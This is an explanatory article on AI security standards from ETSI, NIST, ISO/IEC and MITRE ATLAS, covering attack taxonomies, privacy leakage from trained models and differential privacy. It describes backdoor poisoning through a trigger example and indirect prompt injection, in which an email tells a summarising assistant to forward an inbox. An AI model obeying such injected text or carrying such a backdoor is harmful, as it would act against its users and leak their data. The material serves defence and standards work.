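# Technical standards for securing AI systems: privacy, security testing and proof of concept

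## The standards bodies, their documents and the attacks they address

Technical standards for securing AI systems describe how attackers can mislead machine learning systems, corrupt them or extract secrets from them. They also cover methods for protecting personal data, testing how well a system resists attack, and demonstrating that an attack or a defence works in practice. A central set comes from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, whose committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence grew out of a group that first met in 2019. The international bodies ISO and IEC, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC also work in this area. Most of the documents are advisory, but some contain requirements and a few can carry legal weight.

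### Models, training and security

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes more from data than from rules written by a programmer. Developers choose a structure with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run it repeatedly on examples for which they know the desired output. After each run, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to bring the model's output closer to the desired one. Developers test the model on data they held back from training, then deploy it to produce outputs for new inputs, a stage called inference. In a face recognition system, the training data are photographs with names as labels, and inference happens when an employee looks into the camera at the door. Large language models go through the same cycle with text, and at inference a user steers the model with a written instruction, called a prompt.

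Security specialists judge a system by its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information, integrity means that information and processing are accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (TR 104 221, 2025) applies these properties to each stage of a model's life. Collecting and preparing data raises integrity problems, because false or mislabelled examples teach the model the wrong thing. Training and deployment each raise all three kinds of problem, testing raises an availability problem, and upgrades raise integrity and availability problems. ETSI lists only generic issues for model design and software writing, since TR 104 221 leaves out what is common to all hardware and software, so a team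 that used it as its only checklist would miss stolen passwords and unpatched servers.

The properties also work a little differently in a model than in a database. A trained model encodes information about its training data, so locking away the original records does not fully protect them. A model can also count as unavailable while it is running. ETSI classifies inputs that make a model miss its specification under availability, because the user then does not get the function. Damage to integrity is hard to repair. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (ETSI TS 104 050, 2025) describes the ability to reverse an attack as a key part of integrity, but notes that undoing the effect of malicious examples takes significant retraining, with large amounts of reliable data and computing power.

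### The families of attack

In an **evasion** attack, the attacker alters an input to a deployed model so that the output is wrong, without breaking into the system. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation, which may be a few pixels of an image or a sticker on a traffic sign. A malware author carries out the same attack by editing a program until a machine learning scanner classifies it as harmless. A separate ETSI report, TR 104 066, covers how testers generate such inputs.

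In a **poisoning** attack, the attacker interferes with the model itself, usually during training. According to ETSI, the attacker can put false or mislabelled examples into the data set, tamper with the learning algorithm, or replace the finished model with another. Poisoned data is often very hard to find because data sets are large and come from many places.

A **backdoor** is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and activates later with a chosen input, called the trigger. Suppose a labelling contractor adds photographs of people in yellow-rimmed glasses to a face recognition data set and labels them all as the system administrator. The trained model recognises everybody correctly on ordinary tests but lets in anyone who wears the glasses.

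**Privacy attacks** extract information about the training data. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training set, which matters if, for example, the set holds only patients of one clinic. Model inversion reconstructs data from the model's outputs, but ETSI's documents differ on which data. In TR 104 221 it is the input behind a given prediction, and in TS 104 050 it is training examples. ETSI covers privacy at length in TR 104 225.

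In **model extraction**, an attacker sends many queries to a model, records the answers, and trains a copy on them. The attacker can then use the copy without paying for the service, and can prepare evasion attacks offline, where the owner cannot see the attempts.

**Prompt injection** is an attack in which text makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads. For example, an assistant that summarises email may process a message that contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The attack works because the model receives both instructions and content as text.

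Attacks in all these families also differ in how much the attacker knows. ETSI divides them into zero, partial and full knowledge attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), uses the roughly equivalent terms black-box, gray-box and white-box. A black-box attacker typically knows little beyond the answers to their own queries, which makes this the most practical kind of attack. A white-box attacker is assumed to know everything about the system's data, structure and settings. Few real attackers know this much, but white-box tests show how well a defence works in the worst case.

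### Kinds of document and the force of their wording

ETSI and the other European standards bodies publish several kinds of document, and the kind determines how far anyone is obliged to follow the methods in it.

| Kind | Who approves it | What it can contain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group report (GR) | The ETSI industry specification group that wrote it | Information and advice | GR SAI 004, the first problem statement |
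| Technical report (TR) | The ETSI committee that wrote it | Information and advice | TR 104 221 |
| Technical specification (TS) | The ETSI committee that wrote it | Requirements as well | TS 104 050 |
| European Standard (EN) | National standards bodies, by vote; they must then adopt it nationally | Requirements as well | EN 304 223, on baseline security |
| Harmonised standard | National standards bodies, after a request from the European Commission | Requirements that support a particular EU law | Standards requested for the EU's AI Act |

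A harmonised standard takes legal effect when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a maker who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law it covers. Makers can usually choose not to follow it, but then they have to show for themselves that they comply.

How binding a provision (a single numbered statement) is depends on its verb. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming to follow the standard has to meet, and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI doesn't allow "must" in its documents except in direct quotations. The list of permitted verbs at the front of TR 104 221 omits "shall", while the list in TS 104 050 includes it. Even in TS 104 050, a requirement can demand very little. For example, one requirement is that an analyst shall model an AI agent in adversarial mode as a special kind of threat agent, which specifies how to draw a threat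 model but not how to secure a product.

Requirements also have to be necessary, unambiguous, complete, precise, well structured, consistent and testable, according to Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee. In his talk *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)*, Cadzow (2024) used these criteria to explain why the committee writes no requirements on ethics, since he thought it unlikely that anyone could draft one that met them. TR 104 221 does discuss ethics and bias over several pages, but as a technical report it can describe a problem without specifying how to test for it.

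Every ETSI deliverable opens with a disclaimer. In both TR 104 221 and TS 104 050, ETSI gives no warranty that the text is "technically accurate or sufficient or conforms to any law", and addresses it only to professionals with enough experience to interpret it. This is standard legal protection and does not signal doubt about a particular document. Readers should still take it literally, because publication shows that a committee agreed on the text, and research is needed to establish whether the methods in it work.

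### How ETSI's committee came about

The work began in an industry specification group, which ETSI sets up around a new topic. The group first met on 23 October 2019. In a letter to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises the internet's protocols, ETSI (2019) named three aims: securing AI from attack, mitigating attacks that use AI, and using AI to improve defences. The group started with a threat ontology because, it said, there was no shared understanding of what an attack on AI was. It also took on reports on the training data supply chain and security testing, and was still discussing a problem statement.

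That problem statement came out in December 2020 as GR SAI 004, and the threat ontology followed in January 2022 as GR SAI 001. A full technical committee, TC SAI, took over in December 2023. According to Cadzow, it first met on 4 and 5 December, and by February it had eleven active work items, most of them inherited. Under its terms of reference, the committee is to produce technical specifications, whereas the earlier group had mainly produced reports.

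Much of the committee's early output therefore reissued earlier documents. GR SAI 004 became TR 104 221 in January 2025. GR SAI 013, a framework for proofs of concept, became TR 104 067, which Cadzow (2025), in *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, dates to April 2024. The committee inherited the reports on security testing and privacy as drafts and finished them as TR 104 066 and TR 104 225, respectively. It also raised the threat ontology from a group report to a technical specification. Cadzow counted 16 publications by May 2025.

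TR 104 221 has a new number and new references to the EU's AI Act of 2024, but the three research papers cited in its clause on types of attack date from 2016 and 2018, and the clause has no entry for prompt injection. The committee has since turned to other subjects. Its page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, lists recent documents on reporting AI incidents, the security of AI computing platforms and harm from generative AI, and announces the publication of EN 304 223 in January 2026.

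### The other bodies

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, run a joint committee for information technology called JTC 1. Its subcommittee 27 handles information security and privacy and is responsible for ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for managing information security. Subcommittee 42 handles AI and wrote ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary from 2022. ETSI TS 104 050 lists this vocabulary as a normative reference, meaning that readers need it to apply the document, but ETSI keeps its own definition of artificial intelligence.

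NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes voluntary guidance. Its AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, expressly states that it creates no legal requirement or defence. It is closer to the research than ETSI's reports and blunter about the weaknesses of defences. It says that, unlike much of modern cryptography, the widely used machine learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, so many defences are used because they appear to work and may fail against the next attack. This edition dates from March 2025, and NIST intends to update it as new attacks and defences emerge.

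CEN is the European standards body for general subjects, and CENELEC is the one for electrotechnical subjects. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) writes the standards that the European Commission requested in support of the AI Act. ETSI has a liaison with JTC 21 but, as Cadzow noted in May 2025, had not been invited to address the request. ETSI's documents therefore do not by themselves give a presumption of compliance with the Act, however closely their content matches it.

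ITU-T is the standardisation arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Its work on AI mostly concerns specific fields of application. ETSI names four ITU-T focus groups, which cover health, machine learning in future networks (including 5G), autonomous and assisted driving, and environmental efficiency.

These bodies do not share a vocabulary. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI_TC); Global Ecosystem* (2024), a draft directory of the field, says that insularity is common among them and reproduces nine definitions of artificial intelligence from standards bodies, governments and cloud companies.

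### One attack in three classifications

Three reference works use very different terms to classify attacks like the one with the yellow-rimmed glasses: ETSI's TS 104 050, NIST's AI 100-2, and ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

TS 104 050 is an ontology, so it records how things relate as well as which category they fall into. Its basic statements have a subject, a predicate and an object, as in "threat agent enacts threat". ETSI (2025) classifies attacks on models by whether the attacker forces the model to *do*, *learn* or *reveal* the wrong thing. The glasses attack falls under "learn", since the contractor corrupts what the model learns from its data. ETSI adds that the attacker can afterwards reliably carry out evasion, which belongs under "do", so what happens at the door falls into a different class from what happens in the labelling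 office. In an older threat tree that the ontology builds on, data poisoning is a form of information corruption, which is a form of manipulation. TR 104 221 treats backdoors as a separate type from poisoning, because a poisoning attack needs action only during training, while a backdoor needs it again at inference.

Vassilev and colleagues first classify an attack by the property it violates. This one violates integrity because the model gives a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing, and its specific category is backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023). They then consider what the attacker must control, which here is part of the training data and the input at the door. They call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need both. If the contractor had been unable to choose the labels, the attack would be a clean-label backdoor, which has a different identifier. For generative models,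 the taxonomy also lists backdoor poisoning under privacy.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) organizes attacks by the attacker's steps. Its July 2026 release has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims, from reconnaissance to impact. Each tactic contains techniques, which are the means of achieving it. No single entry covers the glasses attack. The contractor's work is Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), whose description includes backdoors that specific inputs activate. Putting on the glasses is a separate technique, which MITRE's *Insert Backdoor Trigger* defines as adding a trigger to the data at inference. That definition pairs the trigger with a third technique, *Poison AI Model*, which covers changing a model's weights (its learned parameters) directly as well as training it on poisoned data.

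| Attack | ETSI TS 104 050 | NIST AI 100-2 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Do | Integrity (NISTAML.022) | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043), then Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) |
| Backdoor through poisoned data | Learn | Integrity (NISTAML.023); for generative models also privacy | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), then Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) |
| Membership inference | Reveal | Privacy (NISTAML.033) | Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) |
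| Model extraction | Reveal | Privacy (NISTAML.031) | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) |
| Indirect prompt injection | No entry | Availability, integrity and privacy (NISTAML.015) | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) |

Because the documents differ on what poisoning covers, a laboratory that reports having tested a model "for poisoning" may have looked for triggers if it works from NIST or ATLAS, but need not have done so if it works from TR 104 221. NIST and ETSI also use "model poisoning" for different attacks. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their updates. When a participant sends malicious updates, NIST calls it model poisoning. ETSI's TR 104 221 gives the same situation as an example of algorithm poisoning and uses "model poisoning" to mean replacing the finished model.

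ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity label, which the other two lack. "Feasible" means that research has shown the technique to work, "demonstrated" means that someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" means that attackers have used it in a real incident. MITRE rates training data poisoning and model extraction as realized, but membership inference and model inversion only as feasible. This fits ETSI's remark in TR 104 221 that many theoretical attacks appear only in the academic literature. The lack of recorded incidents is a reason to weigh the privacy attacks by the harm they could do.

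The documents are also updated at different rates. More than three years passed between the two versions of ETSI's threat ontology, and the second still covers only systems built for specific, pre-defined tasks, on the assumption that general AI is probably decades away. ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one collaboration with companies added or revised more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, as part of an effort to cover language models and agents, which are systems that take actions with little human oversight. The gap is clearest for prompt injection. NIST lists its indirect form under three properties, because an injected instruction can stop a system working, falsify its output or leak its data. A tester who planned from ETSI's TS 104 050 alone would leave it out.

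## How personal data leaks from a model, and how the leak is measured

ETSI's *Privacy aspects of AI/ML systems* (TR 104 225, 2024) treats leaks of personal data from a model as part of AI security and analyses them in terms of an attacker's goals and capabilities. It distinguishes confidentiality, which protects information that somebody has deliberately hidden, such as an encrypted file, from privacy, which also covers what an outsider can infer from a system that is working as intended. For example, even if a hospital kept its records encrypted throughout training, the finished model's answers could still reveal who had been a patient.

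### Six protection goals

ETSI takes six goals from a 2015 paper on privacy engineering by Hansen and colleagues and applies them to AI. Three are confidentiality, integrity and availability. The fourth, unlinkability, means that nobody can connect personal data from one domain (a shared purpose and context) with data from another. The fifth, transparency, means that people can understand and reconstruct how a system processes personal data, including the legal and organisational side. The sixth, intervenability, means that the person concerned, the organisation or a supervisory authority can change the processing.

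Most of the six goals apply to any IT system. ETSI singles out unlinkability as the goal most specific to AI privacy and the one that technical means can reach. For example, an employer that holds a job applicant's details might find out from a clinic's model that the applicant's record was in the model's training data. The employer would then have linked the applicant across two domains, work and medicine, although the clinic never released a record. Replacing names with pseudonyms protects people less than anonymity does, because a trusted party still holds the key that connects each pseudonym to a person.

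### The four attacks

ETSI's list of attacks comes from a 2020 survey by Rigaki and Garcia. In **membership inference**, the attacker wants to know whether a particular record, say Anna's, was in the training set. The version in TR 104 225 has four steps:

1. The attacker gathers data of the same kind and trains many shadow models, which imitate the target model. Some of them have Anna's record in their training data and the others do not.
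2. The attacker collects the shadow models' outputs and labels each set "in" or "out".
3. A further model, the meta-classifier, learns from these examples to tell the two groups apart.
4. The attacker gives the target model's outputs to the meta-classifier, which predicts "in" or "out".

A stronger attack called LiRA (short for likelihood ratio attack) replaces the meta-classifier with a statistical test. It uses the loss, a number that measures how far a model's output is from the correct one. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes how LiRA fits one bell curve to the losses of the "in" models on the record and another to those of the "out" models. The attacker then divides the likelihood of the target's loss under the first curve by its likelihood under the second:

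Λ = p(loss | in) / p(loss | out)

Suppose the "in" losses average 1.0 and the "out" losses 2.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the target model's loss on Anna's record is 1.1, then Λ = e^(−0.02) / e^(−1.62), or about 5. This loss is about five times more likely if Anna's record was in the training set than if it was not. The attack works especially well on unusual records, because a model is less likely to predict them well without training on them.

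**Property inference** uses the same method to infer a property of the training set as a whole. The attacker trains some shadow models on data with the property and others on data without it, and the meta-classifier learns to tell the two sets of models apart. A competitor could use this to find out whether a bank's loan model was trained mostly on customers in one age group. The attack can reveal information about a group that the bank never meant to publish, though it doesn't identify any individual.

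In a **reconstruction** attack, the attacker tries to recover the training data. One method trains a generative model to take the target model's output and produce the inputs that probably led to it. According to ETSI, the result can be a training sample or a class representative, which is a typical example of one of the model's categories. The harm from a class representative depends on what the categories are. In a model that sorts animals, it is a picture of a generic cat, but in a face recognition system with one category per employee, it is a picture of a particular employee.

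In **model extraction**, the attacker copies a model by training a substitute on its answers. The substitute can match the original in accuracy or in behaviour. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on 20% of inputs if they make their mistakes on different inputs. An attacker who wants to offer a rival service needs only the accuracy, while one who wants to practise attacks on the original needs a copy that makes the same mistakes. The attacker can also train a meta-classifier to infer the target's structure or settings. ETSI includes extraction in a document on privacy because models often learn from personal data, which a compromised model puts at risk.

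### Leaks in federated learning

In federated learning, participants send only model updates to a central server. This avoids pooling their records in one place but gives attackers other points to target. ETSI divides the process into three phases.

The first is an audit of the participants' data and behaviour. Most of the threats ETSI lists here concern quality, such as wrong labels or malicious participants. The privacy risk comes from weaknesses in a participant's own system, which stores the raw records.

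Updates sent during training can leak personal data to the server that receives them or to an eavesdropper on the connection. For example, a model might multiply a patient's age and blood pressure by two weights and add a constant. If a participant computes an update from one patient, the change to each weight is proportional to an error term times the patient's value, and the change to the constant is proportional to the error term alone. For a patient aged 62 with a blood pressure of 140 and an error term of 0.1, the three changes are in the ratio 6.2 to 14 to 0.1. The server can divide the first two by the third to get the patient's exact age and blood pressure. Updates that average over many patients blend their values, which makes recovery harder. ETSI warns that such attacks can reconstruct raw data and that participants may need to protect updates in transit. Encrypting the connection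 would stop an eavesdropper from reading the updates, but the server could still read them.

In the last phase, inference, the finished model is sent to client devices, including those of people who took no part in training. Anyone with such a device may be able to run membership inference or reconstruction attacks on the model for as long as they like.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a tester tries a membership inference attack on 10,000 members of the training set and 10,000 non-members, and it flags 100 members and 1 non-member as members. It classifies 100 members and 9,999 non-members correctly, so its accuracy is 10,099 / 20,000, or about 50.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Yet 99% of the people it flags are members. If the training set holds only patients with a certain disease, the attacker can identify 100 people who almost certainly have it. Another attack might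 flag 6,000 members and 4,000 non-members. Its accuracy is 60%, but two in five of the people it flags were never in the training set.

A better measure is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. The first attack above has a true-positive rate of 1% at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. For every 100 members it finds, random guessing at the same false-positive rate would find about one.

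Many researchers also report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other. It equals the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide a small group of exposed people, just as accuracy does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report both measures in *CheckMIABench* because they consider it a serious risk if an attack confidently identifies even a small fraction of the training data.

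The 99% in the example also depends on how many non-members there are. If the attacker ran the same attack on 10,000 members and a million non-members, it would flag about 100 of each, so only about half of the people flagged would be members.

### Membership inference on large language models

Researchers disagree about whether membership inference attacks work on large language models, partly because of bad tests. A popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed that a simple classifier could identify 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5% using only word counts, without using the language model at all. The classifier had learned to tell old articles from new ones, so a high score on WikiMIA is not evidence of a leak.

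Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training data and the order in which the models saw it. They took an intermediate version of each model and used text it had already seen as members and text that came later in the order as non-members. Since the developers had shuffled the data, the two sets should differ only in whether the model had seen them, and word-counting classifiers scored at chance in telling them apart. Six published attacks also scored at chance, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

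None of the six used reference models, which are LiRA's equivalent of shadow models, because training them is so expensive. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. The attack beat chance, but when each model had seen its data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Training on the same data repeatedly made the attack much stronger. For a model of 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

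The top of the ranking was less accurate than in the example with 100 flagged members. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were members, so an attacker who acted on those results would have been wrong more than a quarter of the time.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang et al., 2026) extended the comparison to 18 attacks and to models of up to 32 billion parameters. It used OLMo 2, whose training data are public, and matched members with non-members by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. Two attacks reached the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them is among the simplest, and compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink that text. This attack averaged 0.59 on general pre-training text and 0.78 on data from a later stage, mainly because that stage included curated mathematics problems, which are far easier to detect.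 When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, more than the gap between chance and the best result.

These results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Attacks reveal little about ordinary text that appears once in the training data, and more about repeated or specialised material. One reason is that models have limited capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Hayes and colleagues trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which would leave an average of about 0.18 bits per token. A model with that capacity cannot store most of its training text, but it can store some passages in full.

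Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller data set, gives the attacker an advantage because the original model is often public and can serve as a reference. The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) runs a text once through both models and focuses on the places where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. Where the guess is right, both models usually give the correct word a high probability, so comparing them reveals little. A company that fine-tunes a public model on customer records therefore faces an attack that needs much less computation than LiRA. For a model trained from scratch, *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* identifies retraining as the main obstacle to routine privacy audits.

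### Memorised text and personal details

A language model can also output its training text word for word. Researchers call this training-data extraction, which is a different attack from model extraction. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. A tester takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50.

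A model can correctly complete a passage it has not memorised, because some text is easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from articles written after training ended. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the later passages gave a false-positive rate of 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent leak was therefore due to predictable text. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so longer matches are rarer but much better evidence of memorisation.

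Cooper and colleagues also distinguish text that a model has memorised from text that an attacker could realistically extract. If the model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of it appearing at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Using a later book by the same author for comparison, they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. An attacker could extract 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some of the remaining passages were so unlikely that no feasible number of attempts would produce them.

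Here too, models reproduce a passage more often when it is repeated in their training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the model Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens in 0.9% of attempts when the passage occurred once in its training data, and in 48.5% when it occurred ten times or more. The 48.5% figure is based on only 26 prompts, but the gap is very large, and another model showed nearly the same gap.

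Two studies tested Pythia language models for leaks of personal details. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) gave the models the text that came just before 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the training data. The 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6% of them exactly, and the 160-million-parameter model 2.7%. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) sampled 32 continuations from the same 6.9-billion-parameter model for each of 500 documents. As a control, a document counted as leaked only if the model produced its email address or phone number after text from that document and not after unrelated text. By this measure, 83 documents (16.6%) leaked. The rate was 35.8% in code and configuration files and 12.1% in prose.

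Both experiments assume that the attacker already has the text before the address, but an attacker does not always need it. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent GPT-J-6B a blank email header 5,000 times and received, on average, 374 different addresses that occur in the Enron emails in its training data.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute that such results show memorisation in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* If a prompt contains the name Jane Smith, a model can guess janesmith@acme.org without having seen the address. They score how strongly a prompt cues the target by dividing the length of the longest string of characters the two share by the length of the target. Here "janesmith" is 9 of 18 characters, so the score is 0.5. Across 32 languages, the largest model they tested recovered 1.08% of email addresses, and the average score was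 0.90 for successes and 0.50 for failures. Once they excluded prompts with strong cues, recovery fell to nearly zero.

The objection weakens Maricato's result, because unrelated text removes the cues along with the context. It applies less to *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), which tested a model that fills gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. After fine-tuning on Enron emails, the model recovered between 1.95% and 6.33% of the addresses in them, depending on the surrounding text it received. It recovered at most 0.12% from Enron emails it had not seen. Those emails should offer similar cues, so guessing cannot explain most of the difference. Whether a model memorised or guessed the data also affects the remedy, because deleting Jane Smith's record before training prevents a memorised leak but not a correct guess.

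An audit that measures only membership or only extraction can miss a leak. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that LiRA, a membership inference attack, had correctly placed among its top 1,000. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Maricato found that sampling from Pythia added no significant information about membership on average, yet the same kind of sampling produced exact addresses from individual documents.

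### Measuring privacy in the data

A developer can also examine a data set before training. *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (TR 104 180, 2026), from ETSI's committee on data, defines 18 metrics for this. Two of them, anonymity and confidentiality, concern privacy. The rest include accuracy, completeness and representation bias.

The anonymity metric uses k-anonymity. The tester picks details that an outsider might know, such as age and postcode, and groups the records that have the same values for them. The size of the smallest group is k, and the risk of re-identification is R = 1/k. Limiting this risk to 5% therefore requires at least 20 people in every group.

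This formula can understate the risk. In one of ETSI's examples, the smallest groups have two people each, and ETSI concludes that an attacker has a 50% chance of identifying a person's medical condition. But in one of those groups both people have flu, so an attacker who knows that someone is in that group learns their condition for certain, even without knowing which record is theirs.

ETSI tried the metrics on simulated readings from aircraft engines and on an extract from the 1994 US census with 32,561 training records. The engine data scored well. For the census data, ETSI grouped people by age, race, sex and native country and reported k = 1, a re-identification risk of 100%. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, reports that these four details were enough to single out specific people. ETSI is more cautious, saying that a combination such as a 90-year-old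 man from South Korea "may exist" only once, and it does not count how many people are unique. Because k measures only the size of the smallest group, one unique person would produce the same 100% as thousands would.

The confidentiality metric is the share of sensitive records that an organisation has correctly protected with its controls, such as encryption or masking. The census data scored 0% because family relationships and a statistical weight that could help trace people's neighbourhoods were in plain text, as expected in a data set published for research. Encrypting both columns would raise the score to 100%, but a model trained on the decrypted values could still leak them.

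## Methods for protecting privacy in machine learning

A finished model can reveal whose records it was trained on, even if those records were encrypted during training. ETSI therefore warns in TR 104 225 that cryptography alone may not be enough, because it does not guarantee anything about what a computation's output reveals.

Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation hide the inputs during a computation. Differential privacy limits how much the output can depend on any one person's data. A model trained on pooled medical records may need both kinds of protection.

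### Differential privacy

Differential privacy applies to procedures that involve some randomness. Let M be such a procedure, which takes a data set and produces a statistic or a trained model, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

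Under differential privacy, one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as a worst-case guarantee that holds whatever else the attacker knows. A smaller ε means stronger protection. δ must be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset, because publishing one randomly chosen record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

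Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes. One person changes the count by at most 1, so the clinic can satisfy ε-differential privacy by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 1 the published count is off by 1 on average, and at ε = 0.1 it is off by 10. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 4,000 but makes a count of 12 useless.

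Differential privacy also limits membership inference. By Bayes' rule, and ignoring δ, the output can multiply an attacker's odds that a given person is in the data by at most e^ε. If the attacker starts at even odds, then at ε = 1 the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 73%. At ε = 8, the limit is 2,981 to 1, which is near certainty.

| ε | Limit for an attacker who starts at 50% | Limit for an attacker who starts at 1% |
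|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

These are upper bounds on an attack's success, and real attacks usually achieve much less. A model with ε = 8 may therefore resist every known attack, even though its mathematical guarantee is weak.

The same inequality limits an attack's true-positive rate to at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. If an attack flags 1% of members and 0.01% of non-members, the ratio is 100, so the model cannot have an ε much below ln 100, or about 4.6. A tester can use this result to disprove a developer's claim that ε is 1, provided the test is large enough to measure the rates reliably. A failed attack doesn't prove the claim, since a better attack might succeed.

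*A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) covers two further properties that make the definition practical. The first is composition, which means that the losses from several releases add up, so two statistics with ε = 1 each have a combined loss of at most ε = 2. Organisations therefore treat ε as a budget. The second is post-processing, which means that nobody can weaken the guarantee of a private output without going back to the original data.

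The guide also distinguishes trust models. In the central model, a trusted organisation holds the raw data and adds noise to the result. In the local model, each person adds noise to their data before sending it, so nobody has to trust the collector, but the noise accumulates. If 10,000 people each add Laplace noise at ε = 1 to a yes-or-no answer, the standard error of the total is about 141, compared with 1.4 if a trusted collector adds noise once. A distributed model lies between the two and usually relies on cryptography.

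### Differentially private training

Ordinary training proceeds in small steps. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of records and computes a gradient for each one, which is a list of numbers showing how to change every parameter to reduce the loss on that record. It averages the gradients and adjusts the model. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), changes this procedure as follows:

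1. The algorithm draws a random batch, including each record with a fixed probability q. With 100,000 records and q = 1%, a batch holds about 1,000.
2. It clips each record's gradient to a maximum length C. The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so with C = 1 it becomes (0.6, 0.8). No record can now change the sum by more than C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum, and divides by the expected batch size B.
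4. It adjusts the model, and a program called a privacy accountant updates the total ε.

As a formula, the noisy average is

(1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

where gᵢ is the gradient of record i and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. With σ = 1, C = 1 and B = 1,000, the noise in each number of the average has a standard deviation of only 0.001. The noise has to hide only one clipped gradient, so a large batch dilutes it.

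Sampling saves a great deal of the budget, because an attacker does not know which records were in a batch. If a step would cost ε = 1 for a record certain to be in the batch, sampling at 1% reduces the cost to ln(1 + 0.01 × (e − 1)), or about 0.017. Over 10,000 steps, simple addition would still give a total of 170. A sharper rule exploits the fact that the losses at different steps partly cancel. For k steps that each cost ε, it gives

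ε_total = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1)

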